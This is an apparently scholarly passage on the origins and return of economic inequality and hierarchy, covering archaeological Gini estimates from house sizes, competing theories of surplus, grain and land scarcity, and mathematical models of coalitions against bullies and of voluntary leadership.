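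Even among foragers and gardeners, a child of parents in the richest tenth was more than three times as likely to end up in that tenth as a child of parents in the poorest tenth. The ratio was about 11 among farmers and more than 20 among herders. Borgerhoff Mulder (2010) and her coauthors give several reasons why herds stay in families: parents leave animals to their children, rich families marry one another, and a large herd may be easier to build up and defend than a small one.

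The economies with higher b were more unequal, as the model predicts, but differences in b are too small to explain the whole gap. Raising b from 0.19 to 0.43 increases the steady-state variance by only 18 percent. If log wealth is normally distributed, raising the Gini from 0.25 to 0.42 requires about three times as much variance. Chance must therefore play a larger part among herders and farmers. This is plausible because a drought can destroy half a herd, while body weight varies much less. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues could not measure the chance variance in these populations.

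They also asked why b was higher for herders and farmers than for the other two groups. They attributed 45 percent of the difference to the greater importance of material wealth and 55 percent to institutions, mainly because herders and farmers passed on a larger share of their material wealth. The 55 percent may reflect more than inheritance rules, since a gardener surrounded by unused land has little reason to leave his plot to anyone. But customs clearly matter in some places, such as Madagascar, where Tandroy cattle herders use up much of the wealth of the rich at lavish funerals.

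The sample isn't random, because the team included every population for which it found suitable data and researchers willing to share them. The estimate for camels among the Juhaina Arabs of Chad comes from just 21 pairs of parents and children. The weights for each kind of wealth are ethnographers' judgments, although statistical estimates from ten other populations gave similar weights for material wealth. None of the forager populations had slaves, so the forager average doesn't represent societies like those of the Northwest Coast.

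### Measuring inequality from houses

Archaeologists often estimate wealth in societies without written records from the floor areas of houses, as they did at the Trypillia mega-sites. They measure the houses that stood in one settlement at about the same time and calculate a Gini coefficient from their floor areas. They assume that richer households can build larger homes and need more room for stores, guests and dependents.

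A large house may have held more people, or cattle as well as people, rather than a richer household. Slaves' quarters leave few traces, as do the perishable houses at Teotihuacan. A Gini coefficient calculated separately for each settlement does not measure differences in wealth between settlements. In New Guinea, "big men" who controlled many pigs and shell valuables gained prestige by giving them away, so their houses were not much larger than anyone else's.

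Researchers disagree about how far to trust house size as a measure of wealth inequality. Nature Middle East (2017) reported that the measure still needed testing on present-day societies. *But some were more equal than others*, a study of Çatalhöyük, a large early farming settlement in Turkey, calculated Gini coefficients for several other kinds of evidence. It left building size out of its comparisons because the excavators saw little connection there between building size and a household's social and economic position. Kohler and colleagues think that house sizes generally understate differences in wealth.

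### When inequality rose

In 2017 Timothy Kohler and his colleagues used house sizes to compare inequality at 64 sites on four continents. Inequality generally increased after people domesticated plants and animals, and it rose further in Eurasia than in North America and Mesoamerica. They suggested that large animals explain this difference, because oxen allowed some Eurasian farmers to work much more land and horses later carried warriors who could conquer large territories.

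The database Kohler and colleagues published in 2025 is much larger, with 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites. They dated each site by how long people in the area had commonly grown crops.

| Time since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet, or no farming | 121 | 0.22 |
| Up to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
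| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

Inequality barely changed at first. The marked rise came about 1,500 years after farming began, somewhat earlier in Asia and later in Europe. Part of the increase could come from a shift in the regions sampled, since Central Mexico supplies 107 of the 335 sites in the third row and Britain supplies 157 of the 241 in the fourth. But Kohler and colleagues found little difference between regions once they compared sites at the same stage after farming began.

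Most of the increase occurred in settlements that belonged to networks of small villages grouped around bigger ones. The Gini was typically about 0.1 higher in the largest settlements of these networks than in the smallest. Small independent settlements stayed near 0.25 for thousands of years after farming began in their region. Their inhabitants may have continued to reject conspicuous wealth, or may have produced too little for anyone to become rich.

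Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025) examined the early period more closely in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*. They compared settlements from the 2,000 years before and after each of three practices became common in a region: growing crops, keeping herds and using animals for plowing. Inequality did not clearly rise after any of them. It trended weakly upward after crops became common and weakly downward after herding and plowing did. The estimates are imprecise, especially where there were few sites, so moderate increases may have gone undetected.

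Inequality did not rise everywhere, even in the long run. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant increase in that region of central Europe between about 6000 and 1000 BC. The average Gini for houses was 0.21 in the earlier part and 0.20 in the later part. Two small villages from around 4500 to 3800 BC reached about 0.6, but such high values did not last. The later average comes from few sites, and archaeologists have found hardly any houses from between 3800 and 2000 BC. Graves support the result, though. Their average Gini was much higher than that of houses, but it also hardly changed, going from 0.73 to 0.75.

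The evidence from the Americas is harder to interpret. Kohler and colleagues concluded that inequality there was still growing quickly when Europeans arrived, while another analysis of the same database found that it had risen and then fallen. The results may differ partly because Kohler's team followed large and small settlements separately. Some American regions clearly became more equal, including eastern North America after the decline of Cahokia, a large town near present-day St. Louis. Several very large cities elsewhere, such as Teotihuacan and Mohenjo-daro, also had modest inequality for their size.

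### Surplus or seizure?

The oldest explanation of hierarchy after farming is that farmers produced more food than they needed, and the surplus supported rulers, soldiers and officials. Kerig and colleagues accept that lasting differences in wealth require a surplus, but argue that a surplus is not enough to cause them. People can also share it, or work fewer hours and not produce it. Lasting differences in wealth appeared long after farming began, which supports this argument if early farming raised output per hour of work. Some researchers doubt that the first cereals raised it.

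Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue in *The Origin of the State* that states arose where people depended on food that was easy to take, and that a surplus did not have to come first. Cereals ripen together, so farmers must harvest them within a short period and store them for the rest of the year. The grain is compact and keeps well, and a tax collector knows where to find it. Cassava, a tropical root, can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it and rots soon after harvest, so a distant ruler can hardly tax it, though it may feed many people.

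Taxation could create a surplus where there was none. Suppose a valley with N farmers yields 10 × √N sacks of grain a year, so that each additional farmer adds less than the one before. Each farmer needs one sack a year, and the population grows or shrinks until everyone has just enough. Without a ruler, it settles at 100 farmers, who eat all 100 sacks they produce. If a ruler then takes a fifth of every harvest, hunger reduces the population to 64 farmers. They produce 80 sacks and eat 64, and the ruler takes the surplus of 16.

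Mayshar and colleagues tested their theory on records of more than 1,200 precolonial societies, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The records rank political hierarchy on a five-point scale, from no authority above the local community to large states. Rulers may make people grow grain, so a link between grain farming and hierarchy could arise even if grain didn't cause the hierarchy. The researchers therefore used the calories that local soil and climate could yield from cereals compared with roots and tubers, because rulers can't easily change soil or climate.

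Growing cereals was associated with about 0.7 to 1.2 more levels of hierarchy, depending on the method. One level is roughly the difference between a tribe and a small chiefdom. Land productivity had no clear effect once cereal growing was accounted for. A similar pattern appeared in other data, including the locations of ancient cities and changes in hierarchy after maize, potatoes and other crops crossed the Atlantic.

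The main result for the 1,200 societies is less secure than it first appeared. Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), in a replication also called *The Origin of the State*, reproduced the original figures almost exactly and then varied the method. Limiting the influence of the highest 3 percent of values for cereals' advantage halved the estimated effect, which was no longer statistically significant. Among farming societies alone, those that depended more on agriculture tended to have more hierarchy, whether they grew cereals or tubers. Some other reasonable changes also weakened the case for cereals. The replication did not cover the evidence from ancient cities or the exchange of crops.

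Grain also can't explain the timing by itself. Farmers in western Asia and Europe grew cereals from the beginning, yet inequality stayed low for many centuries, and in the Carpathian Basin for about 5,000 years. Grain isn't always necessary either. Dried salmon was as easy to store and seize, and Hawaiian chiefs ruled steeply ranked societies that lived mainly on taro and sweet potatoes. The theory better explains where tax-collecting states arose than when families became unequal. These are different outcomes, the first measured by levels of government and the second by house sizes.

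### Scarce land and closed valleys

In 2019 Amy Bogaard, Mattia Fochesato and Samuel Bowles proposed that farming produces lasting inequality when land becomes scarcer than labor. If land is plentiful, a household's output depends on how many people it has available to weed, manure and harvest. Nobody gains much by owning extra fields, and children inherit little of value. A team of oxen changes this because it allows one farmer to work far more land. Families with oxen can expand until the good land runs out, and families without enough land must work for them.

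Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025) tested the idea worldwide in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*. They classified settlements by whether labor or land limited production. In the Americas, where people had no plow animals, they classed settlements as land-limited mainly where farmers had built large terraces, canals or drainage works. The average Gini was 0.24 for the 734 labor-limited sites and 0.39 for the 442 land-limited ones. Labor-limited sites did not become more unequal over time.

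The worldwide averages partly reflect geography, since almost all the Mesoamerican sites are land-limited and almost all the North American ones are labor-limited. But the difference also appears within Asia (0.25 and 0.42) and Europe (0.24 and 0.35), where both kinds are common. More seriously, the classification sometimes relies on evidence such as large irrigation works or written records of wealthy households lending out oxen. Both are more likely in places that are already unequal, which could exaggerate the difference.

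Land scarcity explains the delay better than surplus or grain does, because a growing population takes time to fill the land. It also explains why plows alone did not produce durable inequality. Carpathian farmers probably had plows by the third millennium BC, but Duffy and colleagues think land was rarely scarce there, so people could move away from a village where a few families were becoming dominant. Settlements lasted an average of 398 years in the earlier part of the period and 214 in the later part, which is consistent with people moving away for this reason, though they may have had others.

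The anthropologist Robert Carneiro had already argued in 1970 that states arose where people could not easily leave. In the Amazon forest, villagers who lost a war could clear new land elsewhere, but in the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, desert, mountains and sea blocked the way, so the losers had to stay and pay tribute. Repeated conquests combined villages into chiefdoms and then states. Of the four explanations, Carneiro's is the closest to the power-parity view.

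The most direct evidence on free land comes from the ancient Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest. In *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest* (2023), Kohler, Bird and colleagues estimated year by year how much land suitable for farming without irrigation was unoccupied. They found that house sizes were more unequal when less of this land was available, and where settlements had lasted longer. Washington State University's *The roots of inequality* (2017) reports that Kohler identified four periods of growing inequality among the Pueblo. All four ended in violence and greater equality, and the last coincided with the complete abandonment of the Mesa Verde area.

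The Pueblo results match what the power-parity view predicts when outside options shrink. But they don't separate the effect of confinement from that of land scarcity, because a shortage of free land both traps poor families and makes their neighbors' fields more valuable. To distinguish these effects, archaeologists would need to compare regions where farmland was equally scarce but one was much easier to leave, for example because its people could go back to foraging or join relatives elsewhere.

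The balance of armed force may also affect inequality. In Kohler and colleagues' worldwide analysis, inequality was lower where people smelted iron, after allowing for the size of settlement networks, the scarcity of land and several other conditions. Iron tools may have helped poorer farmers produce more. Another suggestion is that iron weapons were much cheaper than bronze ones, so rulers could arm far more of their subjects, who then had more power to bargain. That would fit the power-parity view, but in the first 1,500 years after farming began, iron was associated with higher inequality, perhaps because few people had any yet.

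None of these conditions made inequality inevitable. Bogaard and colleagues found that land-limited settlements in Europe, western and southern Asia, and South America were more equal where people governed collectively than where power was concentrated. They found no such difference in Mesoamerica or North America. *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* (2025) likewise argues that growth in population and wealth makes greater inequality possible, while institutions affect how much develops. House sizes can't show whether those institutions lasted because people valued fairness or because ordinary households still had enough power to defend them.

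## Models of how coalitions bring down the strong

Researchers who build mathematical models can specify what people want and how they deal with a bully, then work out what kind of society results. Several have given their simulated individuals no concern for fairness, to test whether equality would develop anyway.

### Hierarchy from luck alone

A hierarchy can form even among individuals who start out identical, as Eric Bonabeau and his colleagues showed in 1995 with a simple model. This makes leveling harder, because a group has to do more than restrain a few unusually strong members. Lacasa and Luque later analyzed the model's mathematics in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*.

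Individuals wander over a grid, and each begins with a status of zero. An individual that tries to move onto an occupied square fights the occupant. In the simplest version, the winner's status rises by 1 and the loser's falls by 1, and status affects who wins next time:

Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−η × lead in status))

The number η sets how much status matters, and e is about 2.718. Memory of past fights fades, so everyone's status shrinks toward zero by a fraction μ at each step. If η is 1 and μ is 0.1, an individual that has just won its first fight has an 86 percent chance of winning a rematch one step later, but only 67 percent after ten steps.

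If fights are rare, each small advantage fades before the next fight. If they are frequent, early winners keep winning and pull away from the rest. Lacasa and Luque simplified the model by letting individuals meet at random, and found the tipping point for a large group:

Critical chance of starting a fight at each step = 2μ ÷ (η × (1 − μ))

With the same values, the threshold rate is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. Below it everyone drifts back to equal status, and above it lasting ranks form.

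In a later version by Dietrich Stauffer and colleagues, status matters more when the group is already unequal. Lacasa and Luque found that equality is always stable in this version, but that above a certain density of individuals a hierarchy is stable too. Whether a group ends up equal or hierarchical then depends on how unequal it was at the start, so two groups living under the same conditions could differ permanently because of their histories.

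*An individual-orientated model of the emergence of despotic and egalitarian societies* (Hemelrijk, 1999) simulated the contrast between despotic and egalitarian macaques by making each win raise an animal's chance of winning again. Each of the eight simulated animals had a dominance value, and its chance of winning a fight was its own value divided by the sum of both fighters' values. Males started with higher values than females, but animals of the same sex started equal. Hemelrijk varied only the intensity of aggression, meaning how much a single fight changed the two fighters' values.

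In the fierce groups, the values spread far apart, attacks went mostly one way, and habitual losers drifted to the edge of the group. In the mild groups, the values stayed close together and animals attacked one another more evenly. The two kinds of group differed in 13 respects. Comparable data on macaques existed for six of these, and all six matched. The match shows that one difference in temperament could produce many differences in social life, but it doesn't prove that macaques differ for this reason.

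The review *Game theory in biology* describes self-reinforcing wins and losses as common but not universal in real animals. Where they occur, removing the strongest member won't make a group equal for long, because luck will soon produce another winner.

### When bystanders take sides

All of these fights involve only two individuals. In *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008) model fights that other group members can join. Each member has an affinity toward every other member, which starts at zero and can become positive or negative. When two members clash, each of the others notices with a fixed probability, called awareness, which is normally 50 percent. A bystander who notices may help one of the two. The chance of helping someone is 5 percent when affinity is zero and approaches certainty as affinity grows.

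The strength of the resulting coalitions decides the fight:

Coalition strength = average strength of its members × (number of members)²

Chance of winning = own side's strength ÷ combined strength of both sides

Suppose a member of strength 9 attacks one of strength 2. The victim alone wins with a probability of 2 ÷ 11, or 18 percent. If a bystander of strength 5 helps the victim, their average strength is 3.5 and their joint strength is 3.5 × 4 = 14. They win with a probability of 14 ÷ 23, or 61 percent.

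After the fight, members of the winning side gain 1 point of affinity for one another, and members of the losing side gain half a point. Opponents lose half a point for each other. All affinities fade over time. The individuals in the model don't calculate costs and benefits or plan alliances. Gavrilets and colleagues thought such calculations would have been too hard for apes and early humans.

Alliances appeared suddenly in the simulations. A small increase in group size, awareness or readiness to interfere could take a group from no alliances to at least one whose members always supported each other. Slower forgetting had the same effect. Frequent conflict and long memories also produce hierarchy in Bonabeau's model, so the same conditions can lead to opposite results depending on whether bystanders join the fights.

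Alliances alone did not make the group equal. Members of the same alliance did about equally well, whatever their individual strength, but members of a large alliance could do far better than outsiders or members of a small one. This pattern resembles the politics of chimpanzees more than the politics of a forager band.

A single alliance of the whole group also required newcomers to inherit friendships. In the model by Gavrilets and colleagues, members died and new ones took over some of the affinities of a parent or role model. A few small alliances persisted when newcomers inherited little. When they inherited most of these affinities, members of the larger alliance won more often and had more successors, who also joined it, so that the alliance could absorb everyone within several generations.

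Even then, equality did not always last. In some simulations, the alliance was stable as long as its members had at least one outsider to fight. Once everyone had joined and members could fight only each other, the alliance soon broke up, and the cycle began again.

Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that growing intelligence could have taken human ancestors across the threshold by improving their memory, their awareness of others' conflicts and their ability to attract allies. If so, the convergence view would be partly right, because intelligent social beings would tend to arrive at equality. But they would get there by becoming better at forming coalitions, and might lose that equality if coalitions stopped working. Gavrilets and colleagues acknowledge that whether apes and humans fall on opposite sides of the threshold is an open question.

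The result depends on some generous assumptions. Helpers join without considering whether their side will win, and joining has no direct downside for them. The winners share the prize equally, or one of them gets it at random, so equality within an alliance is partly built into the model.

Gavrilets and colleagues also found that an alliance of everyone can't be stable if fights create more ill will than goodwill, meaning that the average of the four changes in affinity is negative. With the standard values, the average is (1 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.125. If members of a losing side blamed each other and lost half a point of affinity instead of gaining it, the average would be −0.125.

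### How much numbers count

Squaring the number of members gives the weak a great advantage. Ten members of strength 1 have a joint strength of 1 × 10² = 100, so they have an even chance against one individual of strength 100. The table shows a coalition's chance of winning for different numbers of allies and different exponents in place of 2.

| Allies of strength 1, against one of strength 100 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 | Exponent 3 |
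|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 56% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 20 | 17% | 80% | 99% |

With an exponent of 2, a lone individual must be 100 times as strong as the average of ten opponents to match them, and 400 times as strong as the average of twenty. No forager is that much stronger than his neighbors. In the simulations, strengths ranged only from 0 to 10, so two members of average strength would beat the strongest possible opponent two times out of three. Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that differences in strength became much larger, and the number of allies less important, when a few people gained control of weapons, information and food.

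The exponent of 2 comes from a theory that F. W. Lanchester and M. Osipov developed for battles between armies. If ten archers face five equally good ones and everyone can shoot at any opponent, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. The difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers therefore stays constant, at 100 − 25 = 75. When the last of the five falls, about 8.7 of the ten remain, because 8.7² is about 75. If they fought one-on-one duels instead, each side would lose about five, leaving about five of the ten.

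Animal fights can resemble either case. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes battles where members of the larger group gang up on isolated opponents, and others where they wait at the side until an opponent is free. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested whether the setting matters, first with simulated battles in a game and then with real ants. Small armies of large ants did better against large armies of small ants in complex surroundings than in simple ones. In CSIRO's *Ant wars*, Lymbery explains that a large army can't easily surround its opponents in tunnels or difficult terrain.

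Numbers also help less when allies are slow to gather. Larger groups won more often in 25 of the 33 studies of conflicts between animal groups reviewed in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues, 2026). In one study of vervet monkeys, however, smaller groups won more often. Larger vervet groups spread over a wider area, and a group was more likely to win when it was less spread out than its rival. Experienced individuals can matter too. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) found that a banded mongoose group's chance of victory depended mainly on its number of males and the age of its oldest male.

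These studies concern fights between groups, so they are only indirect evidence about coalitions against a member of the same group. They support the idea that numbers usually help, but not any particular exponent. A coalition can probably use its full strength against a bully sleeping in an open camp, but would have more trouble reaching one behind a narrow gate.

### Why a selfish bystander might help

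Helping a victim is risky, and the victim keeps whatever the helper saves. So why would natural selection favor helpers? Gavrilets proposed an answer in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), which begins from the fact that reproductive success is relative. Suppose each member's share of the group's offspring depends on the resources R that it holds:

Share of offspring = own R² ÷ sum of everyone's R²

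Three members hold 2 units each, so each has a share of 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. One of them then takes a unit from another, leaving the bully with 3 and the victim with 1. The third member still holds 2, but its share falls to 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 9), or 0.29, because the bully has gained more competitive strength (9 − 4 = 5) than the victim has lost (4 − 1 = 3).

The same holds for larger groups. If the other N − 1 members hold a fixed total, then:

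Sum of the others' R² = (N − 1) × (their average² + their variance)

The average is fixed, so anything that makes the others more equal lowers this sum and raises a member's own share. Gavrilets calls the resulting pressure to stop bullies an egalitarian drive. This egalitarianism is odd because each member does best when he has as much as possible and the others all have equal amounts. A bully also has no reason to hold back. In the example, taking the unit raises his share from 0.33 to 9 ÷ 14, or 0.64.

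The drive exists only if success rises more than proportionally with resources. If R had an exponent of 1 instead of 2, the bystander's share would stay at a third after the theft. With an exponent of 3, it would fall to 0.22. The drive is therefore strongest where a small lead brings a large reward, as in a steep hierarchy where the top male gets most of the matings. It is also stronger in small groups. In a group of ten with 2 units each, the same theft reduces a bystander's share by about 5 percent, compared with 14 percent in the group of three.

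To find out whether this benefit could outweigh the harm to helpers, Gavrilets simulated 200 groups, usually of ten members, over many generations. Each time a member found a resource, another could try to take it while a third watched. Genes determined how strong an individual had to be, compared with its opponent, before it would fight as an owner, a bully or a helper. Fights harmed both winners and losers, and helpers never gained anything directly.

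Costly helping evolved only when two partners were much stronger together than separately. Gavrilets calculated a pair's strength as the partners' average strength multiplied by a power of 2. Helping required an exponent of about 3, which makes a pair about eight times as strong as its average member. It did not evolve with the exponent of 2 from the 2008 model, which makes a pair four times as strong. Helping also evolved more readily when individuals could judge each other's strength accurately.

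Where individuals evolved to help victims, bullying and inequality fell dramatically, but some bullying remained. Helping could evolve even if helpers were not related to the victim, expected no favor in return and gained no reputation for it. Gavrilets suggests that humans later internalized the drive to help as compassion and a dislike of inequality, which would fit the mixed position. That step is speculative because the simulation modeled the evolution of rules for fighting and did not include feelings about fairness.

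The high exponent is the main weakness of Gavrilets's model. Evidence from animal battles doesn't establish even an exponent of 2 as a general rule, and two partners can't surround an opponent as easily as ten can. But Gavrilets allowed only one helper per fight, and he expects more helpers to strengthen the effect. People who can plan an ambush may also gain far more from a partner than two apes do in an open fight. The theory may therefore apply better to human ancestors who could already coordinate than to the origin of the first coalitions.

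### Gossip as the tipping point

Calmettes and Weiss made coordination itself the cause of equality. In their main simulation, each of 15 males has a dominance score that depends on how much he wants to dominate and how much he resents being dominated. The score rises from zero at birth to a peak at 25 and returns to zero at 50. A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a gossip factor:

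Gossip factor = γ ÷ (1 + (number of members ÷ 150)²)

The number γ represents how well language lets people share their resentment and agree to help each other. The rest of the formula makes coordination harder as a coalition grows. Calmettes and Weiss chose 150 because it is a common estimate of how many people one person can keep up with through gossip.

In a group of 15, the gossip factor almost equals γ, so the whole group outranks its top male once γ exceeds his share of the group's total score. If he scores 0.9 and all 15 scores add up to 4.5, his share is 20 percent, and γ has to be just over 0.2.

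In a typical simulation, one male always ruled while γ was below about 0.15. Between about 0.15 and 0.35, power switched between a single male and the whole group. The group ruled most easily when no one stood out, and lost power when an exceptionally domineering male reached his prime. Above 0.35, the whole group ruled permanently. Coalitions of intermediate size never held the top position, because adding another member always made the leading coalition stronger.

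In this model, the coalition works even if poor coordination wastes most of its members' strength. But if the strongest individual were stronger than all the others combined, they could not outrank him with any γ up to 1, the highest value Calmettes and Weiss used.

Group size matters for the same reason. In a simulated population of 1,500, where the ability to coordinate fell steeply in groups of more than 150, about ten rival coalitions formed, each with roughly 150 members. Calmettes and Weiss connect this with the return of chiefs in large societies. The simulation assumes the size limit, so its results are not independent evidence for that limit.

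Calmettes and Weiss also report that free-riders barely affected the result. They multiplied each possible coalition's score by a random number between 0 and 1, with lower numbers meaning more shirking by its members. The tipping point rose only from 0.15 to 0.18, but the final coalition's multiplier was always above 0.95. The simulation had in effect searched until it found a group in which almost nobody shirked. A harder test would let each member decide whether to risk confronting a bully or leave it to others.

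The model also leaves open how members of the ruling coalition divide what they have. Calmettes and Weiss argue that they would share power because anyone who tried to dominate the rest would provoke another coalition. That is plausible, but they did not simulate it.

Finally, they used the model to argue that equality came before weapons. They took a hierarchical community of 30 and made its violent attacks 200 times as deadly. Deaths from fighting within the group rose from 0.002 to 0.4 per individual per year, and the community died out within 90 years. But this assumes individuals would keep attacking each other as often after attacks became far more dangerous. They might instead have become more cautious with one another, as the Hadza are, in which case weapons could have helped to create equality.

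### Avoiding a bully instead of fighting him

People can also restrain a bully without forming a coalition. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulates individuals who never help one another. In each round, every member visits another, and visitor and host each decide whether to be aggressive or give way. If only one is aggressive, that one receives 1 and the other receives 0.4. If both give way, each receives 0.6. If both are aggressive, the lower-ranking one gets nothing and the higher-ranking one gets an amount *f*, which measures how much rank matters.

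When rank matters little, members learn a convention that avoids fights, such as always letting the visitor have the larger share. Since everyone is sometimes a visitor, the convention can treat members fairly equally. Once *f* reaches 0.4, the top-ranking member does at least as well by always being aggressive, even against an aggressive opponent.

The outcome depended on whether members could choose whom to visit. When they met at random, more of them became bullies as *f* rose. At an *f* of about 0.7, a group of twenty split into two classes, with the top half always aggressive and the bottom half always giving way. When members could choose, they learned to avoid bullies. At most about a fifth of the group then became bullies, and the others kept the convention however much rank mattered.

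Foley and colleagues then let rank depend on accumulated wealth. A member who rose to the top became aggressive, lost visitors, grew poorer and fell in rank. He then learned to give way again, attracted visitors and rose. Everyone spent about the same time at each rank, so wealth evened out in the long run, although someone was always at the top.

This model of avoidance fits the Hadza, who deal with many quarrels by moving, better than it fits peoples who confront bullies together. It also shows that the weak may not need to match a bully's strength if he needs their company. Unlike an alliance, avoidance requires no agreement, and each person can learn it from experience.

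But the model makes giving way unusually profitable. A host who lets an aggressive visitor take the larger share still gains 0.4, so the member with the most demanding guests can become the richest. In a real camp, such guests might leave the host hungry. Hosts also can't turn anyone away, so a shunned bully loses only the income he would have had from guests and can still visit others and take the larger share.

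Both ranks and relationships must be able to change. If rank is fixed, isolating a bully doesn't weaken him. If people change partners very slowly, the cycles become so long that a member at the top may in practice stay there. Foley and colleagues also assume that a bully can't prevent others from dealing with each other. A man who controls the only waterhole in the dry season can do that, and his neighbors have to visit him whether or not he is aggressive.

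## Models of how hierarchy returns

A man who controls the only waterhole can take a great deal from his neighbors, even if they are stronger together, because they can't go elsewhere. Sandra Vehrencamp, whose despotic scale Boehm adopted, used this reasoning in *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies* (1983). In her model, a dominant animal takes more and more until its subordinate would do equally well by leaving.

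### The price of leaving

Suppose two unrelated animals share a territory and together raise 8 young, while an animal alone on a territory raises 4. A subordinate that leaves must first find its own territory, and may fail. To keep the subordinate, the dominant must let it have at least as many young as it could expect to raise after leaving.

| Chance of finding a territory | Young the subordinate can expect after leaving | Its share if it stays | Young left for the dominant |
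|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| 75% | 3 | 38% | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 25% | 6 |
| 25% | 1 | 13% | 7 |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 8 |

The dominant is equally selfish in every row. It shares evenly in the first row only because the subordinate could do just as well elsewhere. The subordinate also gains nothing if the pair becomes more productive. If the subordinate had a 50 percent chance of finding a territory and the pair raised 10 young, it would still get 2, so its share would fall to 20 percent.

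Relatives accept even less, because each benefits from the other's young. *Reproductive options in cooperatively breeding golden jackals (Canis aureus)* gives the condition under which a subordinate should stay without breeding at all:

Success after leaving < relatedness × (output of the pair − 1)

Success and output are both measured as multiples of what the dominant would raise alone. Here the pair's output is 2 and full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so a subordinate sibling should stay and raise no young of its own if its chance of finding a territory is below 50 percent.

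Summers notes in *The evolutionary ecology of despotism* (2005) that Vehrencamp assumed a dominant loses nothing by dominating and a subordinate can escape exploitation only by leaving. Later versions of the model also let the subordinate fight. Suppose it has no chance of finding a territory but a one-in-four chance of killing the dominant and then raising 4 young alone. Fighting would give it an average of 1 young, so the dominant has to concede about 1 of the 8 young to prevent a fight. The concessions that prevent departure and fighting correspond to the two kinds of power in the power-parity view.

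The model also gives the dominant full control over the division. In the 50 percent row, however, the dominant would also lose by splitting up, since it would raise only 4 young alone. Both animals do at least as well together as apart if the subordinate gets between 2 and 4 young. In Vehrencamp's model, the subordinate always gets 2. In the "compromise" models that *A biological employment model of reproductive inequality* describes, subordinates can get more than their outside option, for instance because coalitions threaten the dominant.

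### Why followers might want a leader

Vehrencamp's model assumes a dominant individual who is already in charge. But in a band that mocks, deserts or kills would-be rulers, the members would have to let someone rise before he had guards or stores of food. In *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*, Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010) looked for conditions in which self-interested people would choose to have a leader.

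Suppose 20 people can work on a joint project. Each contributor gives up 1 unit to produce 2, which all 20 share equally, so he gets back only 0.1. Everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each person gains more by shirking. Members of a small group can watch one another and punish shirkers. This fails in larger groups, because watching many people takes effort and each member would rather leave it to others.

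Now add a leader who watches all 20 at a cost of 0.05 each, punishes shirkers and keeps part of the product as a tax. He needs at least 2.5 percent to cover his costs. His followers gain from the arrangement as long as he takes less than 50 percent. Where the tax settles between those limits depends on whether he has rivals:

| | Tax | Leader's gain per round | Each follower's gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
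| Many candidates, and followers choose the cheapest | 4.8% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One candidate with no rival | Up to 50% | Up to 19 | Down to 0 |

The leader does the same work in both cases. If replacing him costs followers something, he can raise the tax by almost that amount before they replace him. Leadership can therefore be nearly egalitarian, but it becomes exploitative when followers have no alternative.

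Whale hunting among the Inuit fits the idea that large joint tasks create a demand for leaders. In northern Alaska, crews of seven to ten men hunted bowhead whales of about 10,000 kilograms under a formal chief, who also managed how people shared the meat. Leadership was much weaker in the beluga hunts of the Mackenzie Inuit. They drove these much smaller whales into shallow water from one-man kayaks, and each hunter kept what he harpooned. War also seems to create a demand for leaders. In a standard sample of the world's societies, 81 percent of foraging societies had some kind of leader in battle, though only 7 percent had a formal one.

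Hooper and colleagues caution that these patterns don't prove mutual benefit. Uneven farmland, for example, gives people a reason to follow a war leader, but it also gives a strong family land worth seizing.

### Deciding without a leader

Even people who all want to cooperate must agree on what to do. Perret, Hart and Powers (2020), in *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, simulated groups that talk until their opinions nearly match. An opinion is a number from 0 to 1. At each step one member speaks to 30 others, and each listener's opinion moves:

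Change = (speaker's influence − listener's influence) × gap between their opinions

The first bracket is never less than 0.01, so every speaker has some effect. Leaders have an influence of 0.75 and followers 0.25. A follower at 0.2 who hears a leader at 0.8 moves halfway, to 0.5. If the speaker at 0.8 is another follower, the listener moves only to 0.206. A leader is also 81 times as likely to speak as any one follower.

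Larger groups took longer to agree, but the time rose much less steeply with group size if they had a few leaders. These leaders knew no more than anyone else and saved time only by talking more, persuading others and rarely changing their own minds.

Perret and colleagues then let children inherit influence from their parents and penalized long debates. Groups came to have a few highly influential people and a majority of followers, and grew from 50 members to several hundred. Influential people got larger shares because decisions ended up closer to what they wanted. Followers still had more children than members of leaderless groups, since larger groups produced more. But when influence brought too large a share, influential people had so many children that followers became scarce and the hierarchy collapsed. This voluntary route to hierarchy therefore requires fairly equal shares at first.

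In *Playing the political game* (2023), Powers, Perret and Currie applied the same process to rules for punishing people who don't contribute. When they prevented differences in influence from evolving, an average of 14 percent of people cooperated and groups averaged 28 members. With hierarchy, the averages were 91 percent and 147 members, but the rules also moved toward the leaders' preferences.

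In the model, groups became large and cooperative without a hierarchy when people accepted a rule without agreeing closely, so size alone did not make leaders necessary. Powers and colleagues suggest that writing and organized assemblies could also speed up agreement. Settling disputes by majority vote might avoid much of the delay too, since nobody would have to persuade the minority.

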